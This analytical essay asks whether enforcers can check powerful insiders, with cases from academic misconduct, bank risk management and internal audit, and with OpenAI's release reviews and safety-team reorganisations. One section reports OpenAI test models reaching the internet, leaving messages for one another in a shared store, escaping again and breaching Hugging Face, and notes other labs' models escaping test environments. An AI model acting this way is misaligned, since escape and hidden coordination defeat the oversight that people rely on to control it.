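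The Duke case is about as close to an informal exemption as the public record of science gets. Duke had a procedure for misconduct allegations and did not use it on a valued researcher. But Perez was a student questioning complicated statistics, and officials may sincerely have taken his memo for a disagreement about method. This explanation is less plausible for the 2009 review, when the criticism came from established statisticians and Duke kept part of it from the reviewers. An AI evaluator faces a problem similar to Perez's, because a claim that a test was badly designed invites a long technical argument, which the more senior person will usually win.

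### When the accusation turns round

People who investigate a powerful insider can also end up having to defend their own conduct. Francesca Gino was a prominent professor at Harvard Business School whose research topics included dishonesty. Zoé Ziani, a doctoral student at another institution, came to doubt one of Gino's papers and criticised it in her dissertation. Ziani later wrote that members of her dissertation committee refused to approve the dissertation until she removed the criticism. By her account, they cared less about whether the criticism was right than about her breaking an unwritten rule on how junior researchers talk about senior ones.

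Ziani and a collaborator took their suspicions to Data Colada, a blog on which professors Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons examine questionable research. In 2021 the three gave Harvard evidence of apparent data tampering in four of Gino's papers, and they waited to publish while Harvard investigated. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed misconduct and put her on unpaid leave in June 2023. Data Colada then published its analyses. That August, Gino sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million. She denied falsifying any data, and alleged defamation as well as breach of contract and sex discrimination by Harvard.

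In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed the defamation claims, partly because the bloggers had disclosed their evidence and readers could judge it for themselves. He let some contract claims against Harvard proceed. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure and dismissed her in May 2025. In August 2025 it filed a counterclaim, alleging that she had used a falsified dataset to defend herself.

The bloggers won, but they spent 13 months as defendants in a $25 million lawsuit, and supporters raised more than $300,000 for their legal costs. A doctoral student without tenure or a following could not have counted on that support. The suit doesn't prove that Gino was retaliating, since people who believe they have been wronged are entitled to go to court, and the judge thought part of her case against Harvard deserved a hearing. But a lawsuit can deter the next critic whatever its motive. Harvard's conduct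 also shows that prominent insiders are not always protected. The university completed an 18-month investigation and dismissed a celebrated tenured professor, which it had not done in decades.

### Rarely exposed, heavily punished

Eminent scientists can lose more citations than others when their misconduct is exposed. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger, 2017) studied researchers who had had a paper retracted. It compared citations to their earlier, unretracted papers with citations to similar researchers who had no retractions. After a retraction, citations to the earlier work fell by about 10% on average. In cases of fraud or misconduct, they fell more steeply for eminent scientists than for less distinguished ones. In cases of honest error, eminence made no detectable difference.

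This finding is compatible with informal exemptions because it covers only what happens after a paper is retracted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a junior scientist who fabricates data has a one in four chance of being exposed and losing four years' worth of career, while a star has a one in twenty chance of being exposed and losing ten. The expected loss is one year for the junior scientist and half a year for the star. The star therefore has less reason to be careful, even though the community punishes exposed stars more severely.

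Penalties for eminent people may be severe partly because they are rare. If universities and journals set aside weaker complaints against eminent people, the remaining cases will be the worst ones, which would attract heavy penalties anyway. Heavy penalties also give a powerful person, and an employer who depends on that person, a strong motive to prevent exposure.

Eminence still helps when blame has to be divided. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined retracted papers with several authors. Citations to the eminent authors' earlier work hardly changed, while citations to their less eminent co-authors' earlier work fell substantially. The two studies asked somewhat different questions, and their results are consistent if the community severely punishes an eminent scientist it holds responsible but tends to assume that someone junior was to blame.

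Citations are also a narrow measure of a career. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist, resigned as president of Stanford in 2023 after a panel found manipulated data in papers from his laboratories. The panel did not find that he had manipulated data himself, but it criticised him for failing to correct the record. Critics had raised some of the problems publicly since 2015, and a student newspaper did much to bring about the investigation. Investors still trusted him enough that in 2024 he became head of Xaira, a drug-discovery company with more than $1 billion in funding.

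### GPT-4 in India

No one has studied AI companies in this way, so the evidence about them consists of individual disputes. One of the earliest concerns a test of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint deployment safety board to review new models before public release. According to AIChief, a former OpenAI employee named Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it.

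Microsoft has partly confirmed this. When Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, made the same allegation to *The New York Times* in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It then corrected itself, saying that some had used an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed those tests beforehand.

Campbell objected to the precedent the incident set, although she did not think the model was particularly dangerous. Before the technology became more powerful, she wanted safety processes that people were known to follow reliably. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the incident as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023.

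The joint board was supposed to review models before deployment, and there is good evidence that Microsoft skipped the review. It is much less clear who, if anyone, could have waived it, because neither company has published the board's rules. Microsoft was powerful, as it supplied both money and computing, but an exemption has not been proved. No evidence has emerged that anyone told Microsoft it could go ahead, or that the board had held a less important partner to the rule. Someone at Microsoft may simply have thought a small test was too minor to need review.

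### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval

The dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, concerns what Altman said about the same kind of review. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave sworn testimony that the court saw on video in May 2026. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing *The New Yorker*, and notes that Jason Kwon ran the legal department at the time.

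Murati checked Altman's claim with Kwon. AI Directory, summarising the testimony, reports that Kwon's account did not match what Altman had told her, and that she sent the model to the safety board anyway. If so, the rule held, and there was at most an attempt to get round it. It held because Murati was senior enough to question the chief executive's word and check it with his top lawyer. A junior evaluator who heard that "legal has cleared it" would probably have accepted that.

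In Murati's account, Altman said the lawyers had decided that the model did not need the review. He did not claim that he could waive it himself. If the lawyers had the authority to make that decision and had made it, skipping the review would have been proper. A false report of their decision would be more damaging than an open override, because the enforcer would believe that the rule had been followed. But Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers, or they may have given different answers at different times. Murati's testimony is good evidence of what she heard and believed, but weaker evidence of what Altman knew.

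Altman has faced other, similar accusations. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman had told the directors the joint safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. In her testimony, Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among*. These accounts support one another, but they come from a few people who fell out with Altman at about the same time, and Murati now runs a rival AI company.

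The jury found for Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict doesn't settle whether Murati's story about GPT-4 Turbo was true. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a charity, and the jury could reject that claim either way.

The directors' attempt to discipline Altman illustrates idiosyncrasy credit better than anything that happened with GPT-4 Turbo. Within days of his dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back. He returned, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Staff had many reasons to sign, including a pending share sale that the crisis had put at risk, and few of them knew what the directors were objecting to. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode concluded that the directors had acted within their powers,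 but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also concluded that they had removed him because they had lost trust in him, not because they were concerned about product safety.

### Two warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The third dispute is about a project and its timetable, and no individual appears to have been given an exemption. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the report by *The New York Times*, whose journalists saw the messages. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols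 afterwards.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety report and concern seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and had slowed some of its AI development, according to Yang's (2026) Chinese summary of the *Times* report for the news site DoNews. Pusateri also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster.

OpenAI's own account of the breach shows that the monitoring was poor. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that a model in training was reaching the internet when it should not have been, and that AI agents were leaving one another messages in a shared software store. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity knocked the store offline. The leaders handling the incident did not know the significance of what the team had seen. They had the store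 rebuilt, and the cyber tests resumed. The agents found another way out within days. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an alert in June had not stopped the tests either.

These facts may make the two employees look more prescient than they were, because a large company's executives receive many warnings and reporters look for the ones that came true. In OpenAI's account, information failed to reach the right people. The emails are evidence of a different fault, hearing a warning and dismissing it, because executives read them and replied.

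It is difficult to say which rule applied. OpenAI ran the cyber tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and says it did so on purpose, to find out what the models could do. That decision covered a whole class of tests, so it was much closer to an exception than to a favour. However, the reduced safeguards did not necessarily permit weak monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it failed to comply with its own internal policies. The state still has to prove these allegations.

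It is also unclear who could waive any such policy. According to Yang, employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most of the day-to-day security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved. If one of them had the authority to accept the risk and did so knowingly, the reply to the two employees was an override, though a badly documented one. The *Times* attributes the reply only to "executives". Citing the release schedule gives a reason for wanting to go ahead, but does not show that the person citing it had the authority to decide.

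A general failure to enforce security rules may explain the case better than an exemption does. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said staff had been raising security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Outside security researchers told the *Times* that OpenAI had also disregarded the flaws they found at first, although Pusateri said the company acts on such reports immediately. If security was weak across the company for years, the tests that led to the breach were not getting special treatment. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments, which suggests the weakness was not unique to OpenAI.

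The *Times* also does not report that anyone punished the two employees. The available evidence suggests that their warnings met with indifference rather than retaliation, although indifference may discourage others from writing similar warnings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty members of Congress complained in October that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter about the breach.

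Two kinds of document would do much to settle the question: any written monitoring requirement OpenAI had in the spring of 2026, including who could waive it, and any record of the company stopping a less urgent project for failing to meet that requirement. The attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI but complains of receiving little beyond public statements and a few dozen redacted messages.

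## Enforcers who depend on the managers they check

An enforcer is structurally dependent when the person she checks controls her pay, staff, information or job. This dependence comes from reporting lines and budgets, so it can weaken her even if her colleagues like her and the company grants no informal exemptions.

Suppose an AI company's cyber evaluators report to the vice-president responsible for launching the next model on time. She is fair-minded and has never punished anyone. One evaluator gets a borderline result a few weeks before his annual review. He could defend writing either that the model may have crossed a danger threshold or that the result is broadly in line with earlier models. He doesn't know how she would react to the first statement, but he knows that she sets his bonus, so he writes the second. This isn't retaliation, because he never raised the objection and nobody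 harmed him. An investigation of the launch might therefore find no one to discipline.

Control of staffing works more slowly. If the vice-president promotes the evaluators she finds easiest to work with, as most managers would, they will tend to be the ones who have delayed her least. After a few rounds of promotions, the senior evaluators may be people who sincerely see little to object to. Control of information can work faster. Evaluators can test only the version of a model that developers give them, and if the final version arrives the day before launch, they will have little to report.

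Every employee depends on somebody, but this becomes a problem for enforcers when the person who controls their pay also makes the decision they are reviewing. An evaluator who reports to a chief scientist with no product deadline can disappoint a product manager at fairly little risk. But when the chief executive makes the final decision, as with releases at OpenAI, every employee who checks it works for the person being checked, and only the board is outside that reporting line.

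### Compliance officers who have to win acceptance

In *Legitimating the legitimate* (2014), Linda Treviño and colleagues studied ethics and compliance officers, whose job is to see that a company's employees follow the law and the company's own code. Using grounded theory, the researchers built their explanation from what the officers told them instead of testing an existing one. Companies had hired most of these officers to help answer outside critics, but the officers had trouble getting colleagues to accept their job as legitimate.

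In the University of Kansas' *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017), Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, gives a likely reason for these challenges. She said that society has come to see business as "rational, profit focused and not very ethics focused", and that some managers find ethical questions hard to talk about and easy to ignore.

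An officer in this position has to win over the managers she oversees, because she needs them to invite her to meetings and tell her their plans. Each objection she raises may make the next invitation less likely. A follow-up by the same team, *Growth through ethical role identity work* (2024), describes tensions that pull officers towards either a personal or an impersonal way of dealing with colleagues. A friendly officer probably hears about problems sooner, but she finds it harder to be strict. The researchers also found that working through these threats helped officers to grow ethically.

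Interviews like these can show how the pressure works, but not how often an officer kept quiet. AI companies may be prone to the same problem because they wrote their frontier safety frameworks partly to reassure governments and the public. A development team could easily come to see the people who apply a framework as part of the company's public relations.

### Auditors told to change their findings

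Internal auditors examine a company's operations and report what they find to its managers and board. Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors. According to the Wisconsin School of Business's *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015), nearly 55% said that someone had directed them to omit or modify an important finding at least once. About 49% had been told not to audit a high-risk area, which keeps the auditors from finding problems there at all. Nearly 32% said they had been directed to work in low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else.

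The study also drew on interviews. According to Miller's slides on the study, a head of audit was threatened with the loss of future job opportunities if the audit continued.

A much larger 2015 survey, which Rittenberg analysed in *Ethics and Pressure*, produced lower figures. It covered 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries. Of the 10,055 who answered the question, 23% said that someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding at some point in their career, and another 11% preferred not to say. Among heads of audit the figure was 29%, about half the North American figure. Differences in wording explain part of the gap, because a finding can be "important" without being valid, and an executive may ask for a modification that is not significant. The North American survey was also done for a book on office politics, so it may have attracted more people who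 had faced such pressure. The lower figure is probably safer to rely on, although some of those who preferred not to say may have received such directions too.

The chief executive was the most common source of this pressure, named by 38% of the heads of audit who had felt it, followed by operations managers (25%) and the chief financial officer (24%). Chief executives also ran about half of audit departments day to day, and chief financial officers ran another 15%.

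Most companies try to offset this with a second reporting line. In the global survey, 72% of audit heads answered to the board or its audit committee for their overall work, and in 65% of organisations the board or a committee made the final decision on appointing them. The board or a committee had the final say on performance evaluations for only about half of audit heads. Even that figure may overstate the board's role, because a Zimbabwean audit executive quoted by Rittenberg said that management usually writes the evaluation and the committee usually accepts it. Boards and audit committees can also put pressure on auditors themselves. Of the audit heads who reported pressure, 12% named the board as a source and 6% named the audit committee.

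Among junior auditors who had felt pressure, the most common source was their own department, at 44%. Rittenberg suggests innocent reasons, such as inexperienced staff raising trivial points or explaining serious ones badly. He also notes that people can honestly disagree about a finding, and a supervisor who corrects a mistaken report is doing her job. But dependence on management could also produce this figure. If the head of audit expects trouble from the chief executive, she may soften a report before it leaves the department, even if the chief executive never asks her to.

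The survey also asked what had happened to auditors or their teams after they refused to give in. A third reported exclusion from meetings and 18% reported lost opportunities, but only 4% reported budget cuts, and about 1% each reported pay cuts and demotions. An employer that checked its records for demotions would miss nearly all of these consequences.

### Independent risk managers and bank losses

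The surveys measure what auditors experienced, but a company might bully its auditors without being harmed itself. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked for such harm in the share prices of 72 large American banking groups, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007.

They scored the strength of each bank's risk management for each year from 1994 to 2009. Four parts of the score measured whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two measured whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average committee. The researchers combined the six parts into one index using principal component analysis,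 a statistical method that sets the weights, so they didn't have to choose them.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between banks), its tail risk the next year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical model. This would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to between roughly 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

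A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would be a sign of caution and not its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years and did not strengthen it any faster than other banks, as though each bank had a fixed attitude to risk. To allow for such lasting differences, the researchers compared each bank with itself at other times, and the link with tail risk remained. However, a bank might have changed its mind about risk in a particular year, and so promoted its risk officer and cut its lending at the same time. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, but the researchers acknowledged that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

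The index is also an imperfect measure of independence. A chief risk officer with a high salary and an executive title may still depend on the chief executive for both. The study links lower losses to seniority and an attentive board more convincingly than to a separate reporting line.

### Paul Moore and HBOS

HBOS, a British bank, failed in October 2008 and needed a public rescue. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by the UK financial regulators FCA and PRA, describes three lines of defence for checking the bank's lending. Each division had its own risk staff, a central department called Group Risk oversaw them, and internal auditors formed the last line.

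All three lines were weak or dependent. Each division's risk staff answered to its head, and their pay was tied to the division's performance. Group Risk sat outside the divisions but had no veto. Jo Dawson, its first director, said the role "was not an authority, it was an influence". The head of internal audit reported to the finance director, which the accountancy firm PwC called a potential threat to the auditors' independence.

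Career hopes added to the dependence. James Crosby, the chief executive, reassured the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, that Dawson had to succeed as risk director so that she could "use it as a launch pad for a more senior role". This may well have given her a reason to please the FSA, but to get that role she would need the approval of the senior HBOS executives her department was supposed to restrain. She moved on after about a year, and three people held the job in three years, none of them a risk specialist. Internal audit, by contrast, struggled to attract talent because its managers seldom moved into senior business jobs.

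Non-executive directors sat on committees that reviewed each division's risks. Angela Smith, one of the bank's most senior risk managers, said that risk staff were under pressure to agree a position with the division before these meetings, so that the directors would find it acceptable. If she was right, the directors could leave a meeting without learning that anyone had disagreed.

Moore was head of regulatory risk for the whole group in 2004. That October, HBOS told the FSA in confidence that it planned to make Dawson risk director, with Moore and Smith reporting to her. Dawson had been responsible for advisory sales, an area that Group Risk oversaw, and her relationship with Moore had been difficult for some time. Moore said he learned on 8 November that he was redundant. He told the FSA that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well. The journalist Ian Fraser reports Moore's claim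 that Crosby personally fired him after he presented research to the bank's audit committee.

HBOS rejected this explanation. Crosby told a parliamentary commission that the bank had not "in any way removed Paul because he was a source of challenge", according to The Herald's *HBOS whistleblower hits back*. He relied on an investigation by the accountancy firm KPMG, which he called completely independent. KPMG interviewed 28 people, found no evidence that HBOS had dismissed Moore for performing too well, and concluded that his poor relationships with senior colleagues were a key factor. Moore replied that his job could not have been redundant because the regulator required banks to have it. But a bank can abolish a post and give its duties to someone else, and HBOS had asked the FSA to approve Dawson for the required compliance role.

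KPMG was an odd choice of investigator because it was also HBOS's auditor and Moore had once been a partner there. The FCA and PRA called the appointment inappropriate even by the standards of the time, though they thought the investigation was comprehensive. Moore did not object to KPMG at the outset, and Crosby complained afterwards that its staff had been needlessly hostile and had interviewed far too many people.

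The reason KPMG gave raises the harder problem. Requiring an enforcer to have good relationships is awkward, because the colleagues who judge those relationships include people he has challenged. But an enforcer is not much use if nobody will listen to him. KPMG also thought Moore could have done more to clear up confusion about his department's remit.

Moore gave his account to Parliament's Treasury Committee in February 2009. *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations* reports that Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the regulator, stepped down as an immediate result. In 2013 a parliamentary commission published its findings on the bank's failure, which UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013) summarises. The commission concluded that the weakness of Group Risk was "a matter of design, not accident". It held Crosby responsible for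 that design, and also blamed his successor, Andy Hornby, and particularly the chairman, Lord Stevenson.

These conclusions support Moore's picture of a bank that kept its risk staff weak, but they do not explain why he lost his job or entirely vindicate his warnings. He told the FSA in December 2004 that the resistance to challenge was in the retail division and that he got on well with the other divisions. The worst losses came from corporate lending (about £25 billion), business in Australia and Ireland (£14.5 billion) and the treasury division (£7.2 billion). A stronger Group Risk might have caught those loans, but Moore's complaint in 2004 was mainly about the retail division.

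### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has moved its safety staff several times since 2024. It set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

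If Fortune's sources were right, dependence had weakened the Superalignment team well before OpenAI dissolved it. The team had famous leaders and a public promise, but it still needed others' permission to use processors that were also wanted for products. It was a research team with no part in approving releases, so dissolving it did not remove a step from the release process. The same is true of AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI. OpenAI disbanded that team in October 2024, when its leader left, and moved its members to other teams.

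The changes in 2026 affected work closer to the release process. In July, Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems, a job that included OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

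OpenAI then disputed a *Financial Times* report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. In its denial, the company disclosed a reporting line that it had not previously made public. A spokesperson told Constantin that the research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement capabilities all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. Constantin's original article argued that the main harm from disbanding the team was that no single team could see all the risks together.

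OpenAI's account is compatible with that criticism. Three specialists with the same manager might share everything, or each might know only their own part. Which happens depends largely on whether Jain, or someone working for her, still has the time and the duty to combine what the three know.

The July merger creates a possible conflict higher up, because Glaese is responsible for both Jain's staff and the research teams. If Jain's staff want two more weeks of testing and a research team wants to start its next training run, she may settle the matter wisely, and faster than two rival executives would. But if she settles it in private, the chief executive and the board might not learn that the two sides disagreed.

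### Whether safety staff should sit with developers

People who favour embedding safety staff in development teams argue first that it gives them earlier access. A safety researcher who attends planning meetings can object to a training method before the company has spent months on it, while an outside team may first see the finished model just before launch, when a delay is most expensive. At HBOS, for example, Group Risk tested whether lenders had followed procedure by examining samples of loans the bank had already approved. By then, even an excellent reviewer could do little about a bad loan. But a company can also give an outside team early access by granting it the right to attend meetings and inspect models during training.

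The argument that enforcers must stay close to the work to understand it is harder to answer. An internal auditor at HBOS said of one complicated lending business that only the people working in it really understood it. The head of that business disagreed, but a senior colleague in risk supported the auditor. Committees in Britain also knew too little about local conditions to control lending in Australia. AI development changes faster than banking, and an evaluator who spends a year away from training models may no longer know where to look for problems. Companies could reduce this problem by rotating staff between development and safety, but an evaluator who expects to return to a development team next year may be reluctant to annoy it now.

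Embedded staff may also influence the design itself. If a safer training method takes little extra time, a developer might accept the suggestion from a colleague but resist it from an inspector. But if the method would take an extra month, the colleague can only try to persuade the developer, who may refuse.

The case for separation is that somebody has to be able to say no to a team without first asking its manager, and a person on the manager's payroll is badly placed to do it. The example of the bank HBOS supports only part of this argument. Group Risk was separate from the divisions, but it had no veto, and some divisions ignored it. In late 2008, risk staff in both Group Risk and the divisions raised serious concerns about how little money the bank was setting aside for bad corporate loans, but had trouble persuading senior managers, including the group's risk director and finance director.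 Neither the separate nor the embedded staff could do more than try to persuade. Separation makes it easier for a company to give a team the power to say no, but does not provide that power by itself.

Advocates of separation also worry about loyalty, because people tend to adopt the goals of those they work beside, particularly when they share a bonus. The FCA and PRA concluded that risk staff inside HBOS's divisions had become too close to the divisions' performance targets. Working together and sharing a bonus are both possible causes, and they need different remedies. A company can pay its embedded evaluators from a central budget and have someone outside the team review their work, but it can't stop them from liking their colleagues. At an AI company, separation would not remove the financial motive either, since evaluators in every department may own shares.

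The remaining argument for a separate team is that it is visible. It has a head whom directors can question, a budget they can track and a name that journalists notice when it disappears. If a company spreads forty safety researchers across ten development teams, it can move half of them to other work over a year without any announcement. HBOS had no working risk committee for the whole group, so nobody added up the risks across its divisions. But a visible team may also be there mainly for show. Ellul and Yerramilli took seriously the possibility that banks appoint risk managers merely to satisfy regulators, and Superalignment was highly visible but apparently didn't get the processors it was promised.

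Most of the danger in embedding evaluators among developers comes from who pays and promotes them. A company could embed evaluators but have someone outside the development organisation set their pay, choose their assignments and hear their objections. The evaluators would keep their early access and technical knowledge, since most of the benefits of embedding come from working alongside developers, and they would lose the most obvious reason to stay silent. HBOS did not try this combination, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it works. The evaluators would still have to spend every day with people they might need to obstruct, and some would probably give way.

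### Who can delay a release

An organisation chart is a poor guide to whether a reorganisation has weakened safety staff. Suppose a company moves its evaluators into the research department, but their head can still hold any release for two weeks, and only the board can set her pay or remove her. She has lost hardly any authority, even though she no longer has a separate department. Another company keeps its safety team's name, staff and offices but quietly changes the team's powers so that it can only recommend a hold on a release, not impose one. This team has lost much more authority, although no newspaper would report that it had been disbanded.

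The effect of a reorganisation on enforcement depends on who could delay a release, for how long, and who could overrule them, both before and after the change. It also depends on who decides the enforcers' pay and career prospects, since a right to delay is less useful if using it annoys the only person who can promote them. The earlier arrangement matters because a team that never had the power to delay a release cannot have lost it in the reorganisation.

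OpenAI's leadership could already overrule the Safety Advisory Group, so by this standard the reported break-up of the Preparedness team did not remove a formal veto. The team's power had been informal and came from choosing tests, interpreting results and having a leader who had all the evidence and could argue for a delay. Some of that power may have passed to Jain. It is unclear whether OpenAI still has a head of preparedness and, if so, whom that person reports to.

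Delays after the reorganisation are the best available evidence that safety staff still had influence. About two months after the changes, for example, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. If Jain's staff asked for that delay over a product team's objections, they still had real influence. If the chief executive decided on his own, the delay shows that he was cautious at the time, but it is very weak evidence of whether his staff could have stopped him if he had wanted to go ahead.

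## How often career retaliation happens and whom it deters

An enforcer who can delay a release will be more reluctant to do so if she expects it to damage her career. That damage takes many forms, and the most visible seem to be the least common. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints of retaliation, breaks down these forms in *Blowing The Whistle* (2011). The board surveyed more than 40,000 federal employees in 2010, and about 400 said that managers had punished or threatened them in the past year for reporting something. The table lists the punishments from most to least visible, and respondents could choose more than one.

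| Form of reprisal | Share who experienced it |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | 8.9% |
| Suspension | 14.7% |
| Demotion | 14.8% |
| Transfer to a job with less desirable duties | 29.1% |
| Denial of a promotion | 38.9% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 50.3% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 45.9% |
| Shunning by colleagues or managers | 63.5% |

Dismissal is probably more common than the table suggests, because the board surveyed current employees and so missed anyone who had been dismissed and had not returned to a federal job. The rest of the pattern is plausible, since exclusion from meetings was also far more common than demotion in the global survey of internal auditors that Rittenberg analysed. A lost promotion is more visible than a missed invitation but less visible than a demotion, because everyone learns who got the job but seldom why the others did not.

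A bad reference may be the hardest harm to detect. A former manager can give one in a short phone call, and the applicant hears only that the hiring company chose somebody else.

*Call on AI companies*, which urges developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes one AI insider who predicted that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

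### What an AI employee can lose

AI companies pay researchers partly in equity that vests, so it becomes theirs in instalments over several years. Suppose a researcher has a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years. If the company dismisses her after 18 months, she loses $1.25 million. Her manager could also leave her out of next year's grants, which would look like an ordinary decision about pay. Even vested equity has not always been safe. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of it, 85% of his family's net worth, when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

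Dismissal has more urgent consequences for staff on work visas. In the United States, a dismissed employee on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. Employees may weigh this risk even if their managers never mention it.

A bad reputation is also hard to escape when there are only a handful of possible employers. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, suggest that whistleblowers may suffer serious social consequences because the industry is so tight-knit. But competition for talent protects some people. Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and a company that wants a researcher that much may hire her despite a bad reputation. This protects a famous model builder more than an evaluator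 who is known for delaying launches.

### How often it happens

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

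The ranges reflect missing information. Seventeen of the 30 people had clearly suffered retaliation and three cases were uncertain, so the lower figure leaves those three out and the upper one includes them. The ranges don't allow for chance, which could easily shift a figure based on 30 cases by 15 percentage points. A bigger problem is that the lists favor famous cases. Like the police cases that *USA Today* collected, they leave out people whose employer listened and fixed the problem. They also leave out people whose employer forced them out before anyone heard their story, so the sample could overstate or understate how often retaliation happens.

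Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found a higher rate in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 27 of these frauds, and ten of them hid their identity. Of the 17 whose names became public, 14 (82%) said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Some had sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fired them for complaining internally or they had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired.

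The same study has a better comparison for outside auditors than for employees. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in another way. The second group helps account for auditors who would have lost the client because of the scandal itself. Dyck and colleagues had no equivalent group for employees, some of whom might have lost their jobs in the scandal anyway. Third-party evaluators of AI models may also risk losing clients if they expose problems.

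A later, larger study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), examined the lawsuits of 897 people who had told their employer about suspected fraud against the US government before suing over it. About 37% said the company had fired them, 16% reported harassment and 6% reported demotion. About 20% reported no retaliation. These people had gone to court, often after their employer ignored them, so they probably had worse experiences than the average employee who raises a concern.

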